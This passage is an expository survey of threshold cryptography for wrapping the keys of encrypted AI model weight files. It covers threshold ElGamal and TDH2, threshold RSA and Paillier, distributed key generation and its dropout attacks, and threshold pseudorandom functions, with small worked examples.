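The combiner can't repeat holder 2's calculation without the share. But it knows holder 2's verification key, which is the group element 2 raised to the share, 2² = 4. If the dealer used Feldman's scheme, anyone can also compute this key from the commitments as 13 × 8² = 4. Holder 2 has to show that the same exponent turns 2 into 4 and 16 into 3.

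Holder 2 can prove that its partial decryption is correct with the Chaum–Pedersen proof from the previous section. It draws the random number 6 and announces 2⁶ = 18 and 16⁶ = 4. If the challenge is 2, holder 2 answers 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, and the combiner checks that 2² × 4² = 18 and 16² × 3² = 4.

In a mathematical group of realistic size, a false value has practically no chance of passing this check. The proofs therefore make the system robust, meaning that the combiner still gets the right file key when some holders send false values or none, as long as t others answer correctly. The combiner can also show anyone which holder sent a false value.

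Each holder receives one request and sends one reply, and the holders never communicate with each other. They can be in different countries on an ordinary network, and a slow holder doesn't delay decryption as long as t others answer.

### Why holders must not decrypt everything they receive

Holders may answer a request they would have refused if they had understood it. Suppose a developer lets its researchers unwrap the keys of small test models but not the key of its best model. Someone with a researcher's credentials has a copy of the best model's file, with the wrapped key in its header, and wants to trick the holders into unwrapping that key.

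Plain ElGamal lets an attacker disguise a ciphertext and have the holders decrypt it. Suppose the attacker has the ciphertext (16, 8) and knows the public key, 13. Multiplying the first part by 2 adds 1 to the hidden exponent r. Multiplying the second part by 13 adjusts the mask to match, and multiplying it by 2 then doubles the message. The new ciphertext is (9, 1), which has no number in common with the old one. The holders don't recognize it, so they decrypt it and return 6. The attacker halves this to get the message, 3.

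This is a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker learns about one ciphertext by having others decrypted. A list of forbidden ciphertexts doesn't stop it, because each exponent gives the attacker a different disguise. Hashing the mask doesn't stop it either, because the partial decryptions depend only on the first part of the ciphertext. An attacker who sends that part unchanged, with any second part, gets the mask.

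*Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Shoup and Gennaro, 2001; first version presented in 1998) gives a precise definition of security against such attacks. The attacker controls t − 1 holders and knows their shares. The attacker can send the honest holders any ciphertexts and see their partial decryptions. At some point the attacker names two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them. The attacker can then make more requests, for any ciphertext except that one. The system is secure if no feasible attacker can tell which message was encrypted noticeably more often than by random guessing.

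Shoup and Gennaro assumed that the attacker picks its victims before the keys exist.

Ordinary encryption systems usually meet the corresponding definition by putting a check inside the ciphertext. The recipient decrypts, tests whether the result has the right form, and releases nothing if it doesn't. Shoup and Gennaro pointed out that this fails when the private key is divided, because the check needs the combined result. By the time anyone can run it, the attacker may have seen all the partial decryptions, and a corrupt holder or combiner would ignore a failed check. The holders therefore need a test they can run on the ciphertext alone, before they use their shares.

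### The Shoup–Gennaro scheme

An obvious test is to make the sender prove they know r. Someone who knows r can already compute the mask, so they learn nothing new from the ciphertext's decryption. The attacker who made (9, 1) doesn't know its exponent, so they couldn't supply the proof.

Shoup and Gennaro call this design TDH0 and found no way to prove it secure, though several papers had claimed it was. A security proof has to show that decryption requests don't help the attacker, which means showing how to answer them without the private key. For TDH0 that requires extracting r from the proof in the attacker's ciphertext, and the known method reruns the attacker from an earlier point with a different challenge. But an attacker can prepare a chain of ciphertexts, each depending on the challenges before it, and submit them in reverse order. Each rerun then requires further reruns inside it,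 so the work doubles with each ciphertext, and a chain of 100 would take about 2¹⁰⁰ runs. This makes the proof method impractical but doesn't break TDH0, whose security Shoup and Gennaro left as an open question.

Their solution was to add a second public group element, which they write as ḡ. In the faster of their two schemes, TDH2, a sender who wraps a file key does the following:

1. The sender draws r, computes u = gʳ and the mask hʳ, and takes the exclusive-or of the file key and a hash of the mask.
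2. It also computes ū = ḡʳ.
3. It attaches a Chaum–Pedersen proof that u and ū have the same exponent. The challenge in this proof is a hash that covers the masked file key and a label as well as the group elements.

Each holder checks the proof first and refuses to help decrypt if the proof fails. Changing any part of the ciphertext changes the challenge, and making a new proof requires the exponent.

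The extra element lets the security proof avoid reruns. Someone who chose ḡ as a known power of the public key, ḡ = hᵏ, could compute the mask from ū alone by taking its k-th root. The proof uses a hypothetical ḡ of this kind to answer the attacker's requests instantly, without the private key.

The same trick would be a back door in a real system. In the example, ḡ = 3 = 13⁹, and the sender computes ū = 3⁴ = 12. Anyone who knows the exponent 9 can invert it modulo 11 to get 5, calculate the mask as 12⁵ = 18, and unwrap the file key without any shares. Shoup and Gennaro specify a random ḡ. A developer who doesn't want to trust whoever draws ḡ can derive it by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody knows its exponent.

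The label is readable text, such as the model's name, its version and the purposes for which someone may open it. Each holder reads the label and decides for itself whether to help decrypt. Shoup and Gennaro's main example is a court order that permits wiretaps of certain people on certain dates. The label on each encrypted key names the two parties and the time, and the holders decrypt only the keys that the order covers. The proof fails if someone moves a label from one ciphertext to another, so in the weight example the researcher can no longer pass off the best model's key as a test model's.

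A label can also name the machine that should receive the file key. The holders can then encrypt their partial decryptions to that machine, though whoever controls it still sees the file key.

The holders must check whether a requester is authorized, because the scheme doesn't. An attacker can submit the genuine wrapped key, unaltered and with its true label, and the holders will decrypt it if they accept the attacker's credentials. For a model that loads 200 times a day, the holders have to be servers that apply a written policy. If they all accept the same stolen login, splitting the key protects it from someone who breaks into one server but not from someone who has the login. Independent checks at each holder would help more than a higher threshold.

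Security rests on two assumptions. The first, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that nobody given gᵃ and gᵇ can feasibly distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random group element. Shoup and Gennaro's other scheme, TDH1, needs only the weaker assumption that nobody can feasibly compute gᵃᵇ, but it uses a new ḡ for every encryption and is slower. The second assumption, called the random oracle model, is that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. No real hash function does, and cryptographers have constructed artificial schemes that are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. Shoup and Gennaro regard a proof in this model as strong evidence of security, and far better than no proof.

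### Threshold RSA

Many key services and hardware modules already support RSA, so a developer may want to divide an RSA key instead. The public key consists of an exponent e and a modulus N, which is the product of two secret primes. The private key is another exponent, d. Encrypting a message M gives the ciphertext Mᵉ modulo N, and raising the ciphertext to the power d modulo N recovers M.

Dividing d is harder than dividing an ElGamal key because RSA exponents behave like numbers modulo a secret quantity that depends on the prime factors of N. The holders can't be told this quantity, since they could use it to factor N and compute d. Without it they can't find inverses, so they can't compute Lagrange coefficients that contain fractions. Desmedt and Frankel gave up on RSA for this reason in their first paper, although they and others later found more complicated ways around the problem.

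In *Practical Threshold Signatures*, Shoup (2000) removed the fractions by multiplying every coefficient by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Each denominator divides n!, so the results are whole numbers.

In a small example, N = 11 × 23 = 253 and e = 7. The dealer knows the factors, so it can reduce exponents of squares modulo 55. This gives d = 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 ≡ 1 (mod 55). For a 2-of-3 scheme, the dealer uses the polynomial 8 + 3z, which gives the shares 11, 14 and 17. The message 4 encrypts to 4⁷ ≡ 192 (mod 253).

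Holders 1 and 3 return 192¹¹ = 93 and 192¹⁷ = 36. Their Lagrange coefficients are 3/2 and −1/2, which become 9 and −3 when multiplied by 3! = 6. The combiner computes 93⁹ × 36⁻³ = 48, which is the sixth power of the message. The ciphertext, 192, is the seventh power, so dividing it by 48 gives the message, 4.

This last step works whenever e has no common factor with n!, which is why Shoup requires e to be a prime larger than n, the number of holders. The full scheme also squares some values and raises the partial results to extra powers to keep the arithmetic in the subgroup of squares. Each holder attaches a version of the Chaum–Pedersen proof to its partial result. The holder can't reduce the answer in this proof modulo the secret quantity, so it masks its share with a much longer random number.

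Shoup designed the scheme for signatures, and using it for decryption requires care because the attacker can choose the number to which holders apply their shares. When signing, each holder hashes the message first, so an attacker has little control over that number. In decryption, an attacker can multiply the ciphertext 192 by 3⁷ to get 177, which decrypts to 12, three times the message. RSA encryption normally prevents this by padding the message in a set pattern, which the recipient can check only after applying d. With a divided key, that check comes too late, for the reason Shoup and Gennaro gave. In 2001 they listed a practical threshold RSA system with proven chosen-ciphertext security as an open problem.

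A developer who is the only one to wrap file keys can instead sign each wrapped key together with its label, as is done for headers in the CryptoTensors format. The holders can then reject anything without a valid signature before using their shares. Unlike TDH2, this approach depends on a signing key, which is kept on the machines that save models. An intruder who steals that key can sign altered ciphertexts.

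Shoup's scheme also relies on a trusted dealer and on safe primes, which are primes p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* (Damgård, 2000) describes a scheme that needs neither and is about as fast. Holders who create an RSA modulus together almost never get safe primes by chance. According to *Efficient Threshold RSA Signatures with General Moduli*, a later protocol can find them in reasonable time, but there are good reasons to avoid them, since nobody knows whether there are infinitely many and their products might be easier to factor than other moduli.

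### Threshold Paillier

Paillier's system, from 1999, also uses a modulus N with two secret prime factors, but it computes modulo N². Multiplying two of its ciphertexts produces an encryption of the sum of their messages, which is not true of the other two systems.

With N = 35, the arithmetic is modulo N² = 1,225. To encrypt M, the sender draws a random r and computes 36ᴹ × r³⁵. M is easy to recover from the first factor alone, because (1 + N)ᴹ equals 1 + MN modulo N². Multiplying by the second factor hides M. For M = 3 and r = 2, the factors are 106 and 18, and their product is 683.

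The private exponent must turn the second factor, r³⁵, into 1 and leave the first unchanged. The exponent 36 works because it is a multiple of 12, which cancels r³⁵, and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 35, which preserves the message. Raising 683 to the power 36 gives 106, which is 1 + 3 × 35, so the message is 3.

*Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries* (Fouque, Poupard and Stern, 2001) gave the first threshold version of Paillier encryption, and *A Generalisation, a Simplification and Some Applications of Paillier's Probabilistic Public-Key System* (Damgård and Jurik, 2001) simplified it. Both adapt Shoup's method. The dealer uses a polynomial to split the secret exponent into shares. The combiner uses whole-number coefficients to get the message multiplied by a known factor, then divides by that factor modulo N.

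Damgård and Jurik warned that the choice of exponent matters. Paillier's original private exponent, 12 in the example, works when one person decrypts in private, but a combined result computed with it would reveal the key. That result would be 683¹², which is 36, or 1 + 1 × 35. The coefficient of 35 is the message times the exponent, 3 × 12, modulo 35. An attacker who encrypted the 3 can divide the coefficient by 3, modulo 35, and get 12, the private key. With the exponent 36, the combined result contains only the message, so the holders can publish it safely.

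The system in both papers was designed for elections, where the additive property is useful. Voters encrypt 0 or 1, anyone can multiply the ciphertexts, and the holders decrypt only the total. Adding to an encrypted file key might also help in two situations.

The first is creating a key from several sources of randomness. Fouque and colleagues describe a lottery in which every player encrypts a random number and the sum determines the winner. The sum is random as long as one player's number is. Several machines could create a file key this way, which would protect the key if any one machine's random number generator were faulty. But a cheating machine that goes last can cancel another machine's number by submitting the inverse of its ciphertext, which encrypts the negative of that number. Each machine would therefore have to prove that it knows the number it encrypted. The machine that encrypts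 the weights needs the file key anyway, so it could instead collect random numbers from the others and hash them together, without Paillier.

The other use is hiding the file key from the combiner. Suppose the file key is 3, its wrapped form is 683, and the machine that will load the model draws the random number 4. The machine encrypts the 4 with r = 3, which gives 1,062, and multiplies this by 683 to get 146 modulo 1,225. The holders and the combiner decrypt 146 and get 7, the sum of the file key and the random number. Only the loading machine can subtract the 4 to recover the file key.

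Both uses depend on altering ciphertexts, which is also what a chosen-ciphertext attacker does, so the basic system can't allow these uses and still prevent such attacks. Fouque and colleagues proved security only against an attacker who sees partial decryptions of messages she encrypted herself. Holders of a weight key can't assume attackers will be limited to this, so they would again need signatures or an added proof that each request comes from an approved wrapped key. Encrypting the partial decryptions to the loading machine is an easier way to hide the file key from a separate combiner, and it works with ElGamal.

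### Which one suits a file key?

The table compares ElGamal, RSA and Paillier for a 256-bit file key, with groups and moduli large enough that the best known attacks on ordinary computers take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. At this security level, ElGamal usually uses elliptic-curve points of about 33 bytes each, while RSA and Paillier need a modulus of about 3,072 bits.

| | ElGamal with the Shoup–Gennaro check (TDH2) | RSA with Shoup's method | Paillier |
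|---|---|---|---|
| What must be hard | Recognising g raised to a × b from gᵃ and gᵇ | Undoing the power e modulo N | Distinguishing N-th powers modulo N² from random numbers |
| Messages per decryption | One request and one reply per holder | The same | The same |
| Size of the wrapped key | About 160 bytes, plus the label | 384 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Can holders reject altered ciphertexts? | Yes, built in | Only with an added signature or proof | Only with an added signature or proof |
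| Creating the key without a dealer | Fairly easy, since any number modulo a public prime will do | Hard, since nobody may learn the factors of N | Hard, for the same reason |

The differences in size are negligible next to a weight file, and the differences in speed don't matter either. Damgård and Jurik counted 17 multiplications to encrypt with a common RSA exponent and about three per bit of the modulus with ElGamal, but even several thousand multiplications take only milliseconds. Their generalisation of Paillier's system fits longer messages into one ciphertext with less overhead, which doesn't help with a 32-byte message.

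TDH2 seems the best of the three for a new system. Only TDH2 lets holders reject a disguised request without relying on another key, and its dealer is the easiest to replace. However, existing key services may not support it.

RSA is easier to fit into existing equipment. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project looks for threshold schemes that are interchangeable with ordinary ones, so that standard software can, for example, verify a signature made jointly by several parties. Similarly, a machine that can wrap a file key with RSA doesn't have to change when the developer divides the private key among five holders. Only the decrypting side needs new software, including the signature check. Paillier would make sense only if the developer also had a reason to compute on encrypted keys.

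A large quantum computer would break all three, and an attacker can store a wrapped key today and wait.

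## Can a key be created that no one ever holds?

Threshold decryption keeps the private key in shares, but the dealer who split the key had all of it on one machine. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) calls the trusted dealer "a single point of compromise". Anyone who copied the key before it was split can unwrap every file key wrapped since, without sending the share holders a request. The key may also have been copied by accident, for example if the operating system swapped it to disk or a backup program saved it. Deleting the original doesn't prove that no copies exist.

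Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Several parties each contribute a random number, and the private key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody ever computes. This works for a wrapping key but not for the file key, because the machine that encrypts the weights has to know the file key.

A developer whose current wrapping key came from a dealer can create a new one through distributed key generation and use it to rewrap the file keys. But anyone who kept the old wrapping key and an old copy of the file can still open that copy.

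### Pedersen's protocol

Pedersen published the best-known protocol in 1991. Every party acts as the dealer of its own random number, using Feldman's scheme:

1. Each party draws a random polynomial of degree t − 1. Its value at zero, s, is the party's contribution to the private key.
2. Each party publishes a hash of gˢ. When all the hashes are in, the parties publish their Feldman commitments, and everyone checks that the first commitment matches the hash.
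3. Each party privately sends every holder a share of its contribution, which the holder checks against the commitments.
4. Holders who received bad shares complain, as they would about a single dealer. The others exclude any party that draws t complaints or can't answer one with a valid share.
5. Each holder adds up the shares from the remaining parties. The total is its share of the private key.
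6. Multiplying the first commitments of the remaining parties gives the public key.

The parties are usually the future holders themselves. Here is a 2-of-3 example with shares modulo 11 and the powers of 2 modulo 23 as the group:

| Party and polynomial | Commitments | Share for holder 1 | Share for holder 2 | Share for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1: 4 + 2z | 16, 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Party 2: 9 + 5z | 6, 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
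| Party 3: 5 + 7z | 9, 13 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The public key is 16 × 6 × 9 = 13 modulo 23. The private key is 4 + 9 + 5 = 7 modulo 11, but no party knows more than one of these three numbers. The three polynomials sum to 7 + 3z, and the totals 10, 2 and 5 lie on that sum. These totals are the same shares a dealer handed out in the threshold ElGamal example, so the holders can decrypt in the same way.

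The sum is random as long as at least one honest party's contribution is random. If a party fails to delete its polynomial, the key still stays secret as long as fewer than t parties are corrupt. The attacker then learns the corrupt parties' contributions and at most t − 1 shares of each other party's contribution, and those shares reveal nothing beyond what the public commitments already do.

### Choosing the key by dropping out

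*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues, 2007) revisits an attack on this protocol that the same researchers first published in 1999. The attack lets two corrupt parties influence the public key, though they can't learn the private one.

Suppose two attackers, parties 1 and 2, want the public key to end in a 0 bit in a 3-of-5 scheme. Party 1 sends false shares to two honest holders, who complain. Two complaints are not enough to exclude party 1. All the commitments are public by now, so the attackers can calculate the public key both with and without party 1's contribution. If the key with the contribution ends in 0, party 1 answers the complaints with the correct shares and stays in. Otherwise party 2 makes a third complaint and the others have to exclude party 1. Each of the two possible keys ends in 0 with probability 1/2,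 so the attackers get their 0 with probability 3/4.

One party can do the same by refusing to answer a complaint. In the 2-of-3 example, party 3 sends holder 1 a false share and waits. If it wants an odd public key, it publishes the correct share and the key is 13. If it wants an even one, it stays silent, the others exclude it, and the key is 16 × 6 = 4. The hashes in step 2 don't prevent this, because party 3 fixed its contribution honestly and decided only later whether to withdraw it.

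The repair is to settle who takes part before anyone can calculate the public key. In the first phase, the parties share their contributions using Pedersen's commitments, which reveal nothing about gˢ, then deal with complaints and fix the list of participants. In the second phase, they publish Feldman commitments for the same polynomials. If a party now refuses or publishes false values, it stays on the list, and the others recover its contribution by pooling their shares of it. If party 3 refused in the example, holders 1 and 2 would combine their shares, 1 and 8, to get 2 × 1 − 8 = 5 modulo 11, and the public key would still be 13. This works if at least t holders are honest.

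Katz writes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most protocols that assume timely messages let a single corrupt party either bias the key or block its creation. Katz also proved that no one-round protocol can prevent bias, whatever the parties set up beforehand. A three-round protocol in *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* guarantees that the parties end up with a key if a majority of them are honest.

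### Does the bias matter for a wrapping key?

Whether Pedersen's simpler protocol is secure enough depends on what the key is for. Gennaro and colleagues later found that it is secure enough for some systems, including a threshold version of Schnorr signatures. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) note in *Chainlink DKG* that the same bias makes threshold signatures insecure under ECDSA, another common signature system.

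With ElGamal encryption, the bias doesn't help a thief who has only the wrapped file key and the public key. In the example, the contributions of the honest parties, 1 and 2, add up to 2. In the ciphertext from the previous section, the first part is u = 16 and the mask is 18. The mask for the honest parties' sum alone would be 16² = 3. Multiplying this by 16⁵ = 6, which party 3 can compute from its own contribution, gives 18. Anyone who could find the mask for the biased key could divide it by 6 to get the mask for the honest parties' key, which party 3 can't influence. Breaking encryption under the biased key is therefore at least as hard as breaking ordinary ElGamal.

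This argument doesn't cover an attacker who also gets the holders to decrypt ciphertexts. Shoup and Gennaro's proof for TDH2 does, but it assumes that a trusted dealer drew the key at random, so it doesn't automatically apply to a key that somebody biased. A developer creates a wrapping key perhaps once a year, so the extra phase adds little work. It seems better to use the repaired protocol than to rely on a separate security argument for each use of the key.

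### A symmetric key without a dealer

The same idea works for a symmetric wrapping key. Each party draws 32 random bytes, splits them with Shamir's scheme in GF(2⁸), and sends every holder a share. Each holder takes the exclusive-or of the shares it received. The results are shares of a key equal to the exclusive-or of all the contributions, and any 32 bytes are a valid key.

There is no public key, so the parties publish nothing from which a cheater could calculate the resulting key. If they also use Pedersen's commitments (working modulo a prime instead of in GF(2⁸)), holders can check their shares and the contributions stay perfectly hidden. A party can still withdraw, but without knowing which key will result, so the protocol needs no second phase to defeat the dropout attack.

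Creating a wrapping key that no one holds is easier than using it without anyone holding it, because combining the shares to unwrap a file key puts the whole wrapping key on one machine.

### A modulus whose factors nobody knows

RSA and Paillier keys are much harder to create without a dealer. The parties need a public modulus N = p × q, but whoever knows p and q can calculate the private key. They can't let one party pick p and another pick q, because either party could divide N by its own prime to get the other prime.

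Boneh and Franklin published the first practical method in 1997. Each party draws two random numbers. The sum of everyone's first numbers is p and the sum of their second numbers is q, so no party knows either. The parties share their numbers with Shamir's scheme. Each party adds the shares it receives to get a share of p and a share of q, then multiplies the two. The products lie on a polynomial of degree 2(t − 1) whose value at zero is N = pq. The parties add shares of zero to hide everything else about the polynomial, and then 2t − 1 of them can recover N and publish it.

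They then have to test whether p and q are prime without seeing them. The test requires both to leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Suppose three parties drew these numbers:

| | Part of p | Part of q |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Party 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Party 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum | 11 | 23 |

N is 253. The parties agree on a suitable random number, here 3. Party 1 raises it to the power (N + 1 − 3 − 11)/4 = 60, which gives 243 modulo 253. The other two parties each add their own numbers and divide the sum by 4 to get their exponents, so party 2 calculates 3² = 9 and party 3 calculates 3³ = 27. The product 9 × 27 is also 243, so N passes. If p and q are both prime, party 1's result always equals the product of the others or its negative modulo N.

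If party 3 had drawn 8 instead of 4 for p, then p would be 15, which isn't prime, and N would be 345. With the random number 2, party 1 would get 2⁸³ mod 345 = 248, and the others would together get 2² × 2⁴ = 64. Neither 64 nor its negative, 281, equals 248, so the parties would discard N. A bad modulus can pass by chance up to half the time, so the parties repeat the test with other random numbers. They also need one more check to catch a few unusual bad moduli.

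Most of the computation goes into failed attempts. For a 3,072-bit modulus, p and q have about 1,536 bits each, and roughly one odd number in 530 of that size is prime. Both must be prime in the same attempt, so only about one pair in 280,000 works, although it takes the parties little computation to rule out many candidates that have small factors.

The parties also need shares of the private exponent. In the example, the exponent depends on the secret quantity N + 1 − p − q = 220, which the parties hold as the pieces 240, −8 and −12. With the public exponent 7, they reveal only the remainder of 220 on division by 7, which is 3. Because 1 + 2 × 3 is a multiple of 7, 1 + 2 × 220 = 441 is too, and 441/7 = 63 is a valid private exponent. Each party calculates its share of the exponent from its own piece, and a trial decryption corrects the rounding.

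*Improved Distributed RSA Key Generation Using the Miller-Rabin Test* (Burkhardt, Damgård and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Boneh–Franklin test with the Miller-Rabin test, which software normally uses to find primes. For large moduli, such as 4,096 bits, a single run of the test has a negligible chance of error. The paper's main contribution is a way to check divisibility while p and q stay split into shares. In experiments with an honest majority, the protocol was much faster than Boneh and Franklin's. The basic version assumes that all parties follow the protocol, but Burkhardt and colleagues say that known techniques can protect it against cheating with little overhead. Chuang and colleagues propose another test that works for any odd primes, not only those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

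Paillier keys need the same kind of modulus. *Distributed Key Generation*, a software package from the Dutch research organisation TNO, creates one without a dealer, but it also assumes that every party follows the protocol. That assumption is too strong for the custodians of a valuable weight key. A developer without existing RSA equipment can avoid generating such a modulus by using ElGamal.

### Missing parties and conflicting messages

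Pedersen's protocol can exclude a party that fails to contribute and continue without it. Some protocols stop instead, such as the one in *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023), which aborts if any proof or share fails its check. Five colleagues who know one another can find out what went wrong and start again. But if a party can see the public key before causing an abort, each restart gives it another chance at a key it likes.

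The parties must also agree on whom they excluded. Suppose party 3 convinces holder 3 that the others excluded party 3's contribution, while holders 1 and 2 keep it. Holder 3 then adds only 10 and 2 and gets the share 1 instead of 5. Holders 1 and 2 can still use the correct key, 7, but holders 1 and 3 would use 9. As with a single dealer, a broadcast channel or a comparison of hashes prevents this. Several different groups of t holders should also decrypt a test message, which they can do without assembling the private key.

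The wallet company Dfns warned in a presentation listed in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026) that writing the software that delivers these messages is error-prone. In Dfns's design, a central server relays the messages, and the parties agree on the list of participants in one round. Each run has a unique number, so nobody can pass off messages from an earlier run as new. According to Dfns, an attacker who takes over the relay server can do no worse than interrupt the protocol.

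A more basic problem arises on an asynchronous network, where messages can take any length of time. The parties can't tell whether a silent party has failed or is only slow, so they must go on without some contributions and agree on which ones to count. Fast agreement on such a network usually relies on shared random numbers that no one can predict, and a standard way to produce those requires a shared key, which the parties don't have yet. *Threshold Logical Clocks* avoids this circularity by having the parties run the first key generation by hand or on a network with known time limits. For a weight key, they could do this on a scheduled video call.

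### Proving that a contribution is one's own

Without the hashes in step 2, a party that publishes last could choose its contribution to cancel the others. In a 3-of-3 version of the example, Party 3 sees the commitments 16 and 6 and publishes 12. The public key becomes 16 × 6 × 12 = 2 modulo 23, for which the private key is 1. Party 3 chose that key pair in advance and found 12 by dividing 2 by the other two commitments, so it alone can decrypt everything.

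Party 3 doesn't know the exponent that gives 12, but can still send the other two holders shares that pass Feldman's check, because two points don't determine a polynomial of degree 2. This attack fails when at least t honest holders check their shares, because anyone who can calculate t shares can also calculate the contribution. A 3-of-5 scheme with two corrupt parties is therefore safe from this attack, but in a 4-of-5 scheme two corrupt parties could learn the whole key.

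The protocol in *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures* prevents this with a proof of knowledge, a simpler relative of the Chaum–Pedersen proof. Party 1, whose contribution is 4, draws the random number 3 and announces 2³ = 8. If the challenge is 5, it answers 3 − 4 × 5 = 5 modulo 11, and the others check that 2⁵ × 16⁵ = 8. The challenge is a hash that includes the party's number and a public string, so nobody can copy the proof from another party or replay an old one.

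The proof shows that a party knows its contribution, but not that the party chose it at random. A party could contribute 4 every time and still pass. This is harmless as long as at least one honest party's contribution is unpredictable.

### Measured protocols and a deployment

Breidenbach and colleagues designed their protocol for Chainlink, whose networks of servers supply outside data to blockchains. Each dealer encrypts its contribution and shares the decryption key among all the dealers. Once the dealers agree on a list of encrypted contributions, they decrypt them together. This prevents the dropout attack because no dealer sees another's contribution before the list is final, and none can withdraw afterwards, since the others can decrypt its contribution without it.

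The company measured the protocol on up to 31 rented servers in eight data centres, from San Francisco to Singapore. In 95 percent of runs, four servers finished in under 2 seconds, 16 in about 6 seconds and 31 in about 22 seconds. Each server sent about 117 KB when there were four servers and 4.9 MB when there were 31. Raising the recovery threshold from 11 to 21 of the 31 servers increased the time to about 40 seconds. These are the company's own figures, but even if the real times were ten times longer, the delay would hardly matter for a wrapping key.

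The dealers can be different machines from the holders, who don't have to send anything or be online. This is particularly useful for weight keys, because five custodians could keep their shares on devices that never touch a network while servers at several organisations create the key. Each custodian would later receive a package of encrypted shares, check it, and decrypt their own share.

In Chainlink's implementation, the dealers agree on the list themselves. This works only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt, so with five dealers, at most one can be.

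In its call for threshold schemes, NIST lists eleven entries that cover key generation for its own standards. All but one, TORTL, also cover signing or encryption. TORTL comes from a team of three, and its write-up is dated 19 October 2026. It is meant to create keys for "EC and ML". EC stands for elliptic curves, and ML presumably stands for the module lattices in NIST's newer standards, not machine learning. The team has declared that patents may apply. NIST's entry for TORTL gives no running times.

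Pedersen's protocol is already used in practice. Fedimint is software that lets a group of people jointly hold bitcoin for a community. According to Fedimint's *Distributed Key Generation*, the servers run the protocol twice when a group is created, once for a signing key and once for a decryption key. The decryption key is close to what a developer would need to wrap file keys. The operators of drand, a public source of random numbers, also generate a shared key together and use it to sign each new value.

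### What the parties still have to trust

Nobody has the whole key, but any t corrupt holders can assemble it, as they could with a dealer's shares. Each holder also trusts the device that creates and stores its share. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) reduces this risk by running distributed key generation among several chips inside the device, so that a chip with a hidden malicious circuit never has the whole key. Every decryption needs all the chips, so the key stays secret if at least one is honest but becomes unusable if any of them breaks. A holder could protect a share of a weight key in the same way, with chips from different manufacturers.

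The software is harder to divide. If all five holders run the same program, whoever can alter it can make it send out every share, and so learn as much as a dishonest dealer would have. A weak random number generator that they all use is as dangerous. An attacker who can list its possible outputs can compare them with the published commitments and add up the matching outputs to get the private key, without stealing a share. This attack fails if even one party gets its contribution from dice or from a generator that the others don't use. Protecting against altered software takes more effort, because the holders would need programs written by different people, or would at least have to check independently that the program they run matches source code they have reviewed.

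## Can a symmetric key be used while it stays in shares?

Threshold symmetric encryption lets the holders of a symmetric wrapping key use it without assembling it on one machine. To wrap or unwrap a file key, a machine sends a request to the holders, and at least t of them reply with values computed from their shares.

Threshold symmetric encryption needs the holders for both encryption and decryption, whereas threshold public-key encryption needs them only for decryption. Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *HiSE*, consider this an advantage of the symmetric approach, because letting anyone encrypt gives attackers a way to corrupt or poison stored data. If the wrapping key is public, an attacker could encrypt altered weights under a new file key, wrap that key and replace the developer's file. To do this with a symmetric wrapping key, the attacker would need help from t holders, who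 can authenticate each requester and log each request. Signing the file header gives similar protection in a public-key system, but the developer must then guard the signing key. With the symmetric approach, however, a machine must reach t holders every time it saves a model.

### Sharing a pseudorandom function

Most of these schemes use a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input x into an output that looks random. *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* defines such functions as easy to choose and compute, but hard to distinguish from a function chosen completely at random if you don't know the key and can only ask for values at inputs of your choice. The value at a new input can therefore serve as a fresh encryption key.

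Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, in *Distributed Pseudo-Random Functions and KDCs* (1999), showed how to divide a pseudo-random function among servers. A user sends an input to any authorised group of servers and computes the function's value from their replies. Every authorised group must produce the same value. One intended application was a long-term repository for encrypted data, which is close to what a developer needs for archived weights. Micali and Sidney, in *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions*, had earlier proposed a method for key escrow.

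**Replicated keys.** This construction needs only an ordinary pseudorandom function, such as one built from AES. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a dealer draws one key for each of the ten pairs of holders and gives it to the three holders outside that pair, so every holder has six of the ten keys. The shared function's value at x is the exclusive-or of the ordinary function's values at x under all ten keys.

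Any three holders have all ten keys between them, because only two holders lack any given key. Any two holders together lack exactly one key, the one withheld from their pair, and without its contribution the result looks random to them. When three holders answer a request, a fixed rule assigns each key to one of them, so each key counts only once. Each holder returns the exclusive-or of the values it computed, and the requester combines the three replies by exclusive-or.

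The number of keys grows as quickly as the number of locks in Shamir's cabinet puzzle. A 10-of-20 scheme needs 167,960 keys, one for each group of nine holders, and each holder must store 92,378 of them. Those keys take up about 3 MB, which is manageable. A 15-of-30 scheme, however, needs more than 145 million keys.

Replicated keys don't require a trusted dealer. One member of each group of three can randomly generate that group's key and send it to the other two. If that member is corrupt, the attacker would have known the key anyway. The three should compare hashes of the key in case the member sent different versions.

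However, holders can't refresh these keys the way they can Shamir shares, because changing any key changes the function. When a holder leaves, the developer has to replace the keys that holder knew and wrap every file key again.

**A shared exponent.** In this construction, which works for any threshold, each holder has one number, a Shamir share of a secret exponent s. To evaluate the function at x, the holders hash x to an element of a group where discrete logarithms are hard to compute, then together raise that element to the power s.

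The group can again be the powers of 2 modulo 23, with s = 7 and the 2-of-3 shares 10, 2 and 5. Suppose x hashes to 9. Holder 1 returns 9¹⁰ = 18 and holder 2 returns 9² = 12. Their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and −1, so the requester computes 18² × 12⁻¹ = 4, which is 9⁷. Holders 1 and 3 return 18 and 8. Their coefficients are 7 and 5, so the requester computes 18⁷ × 8⁵, which is also 4.

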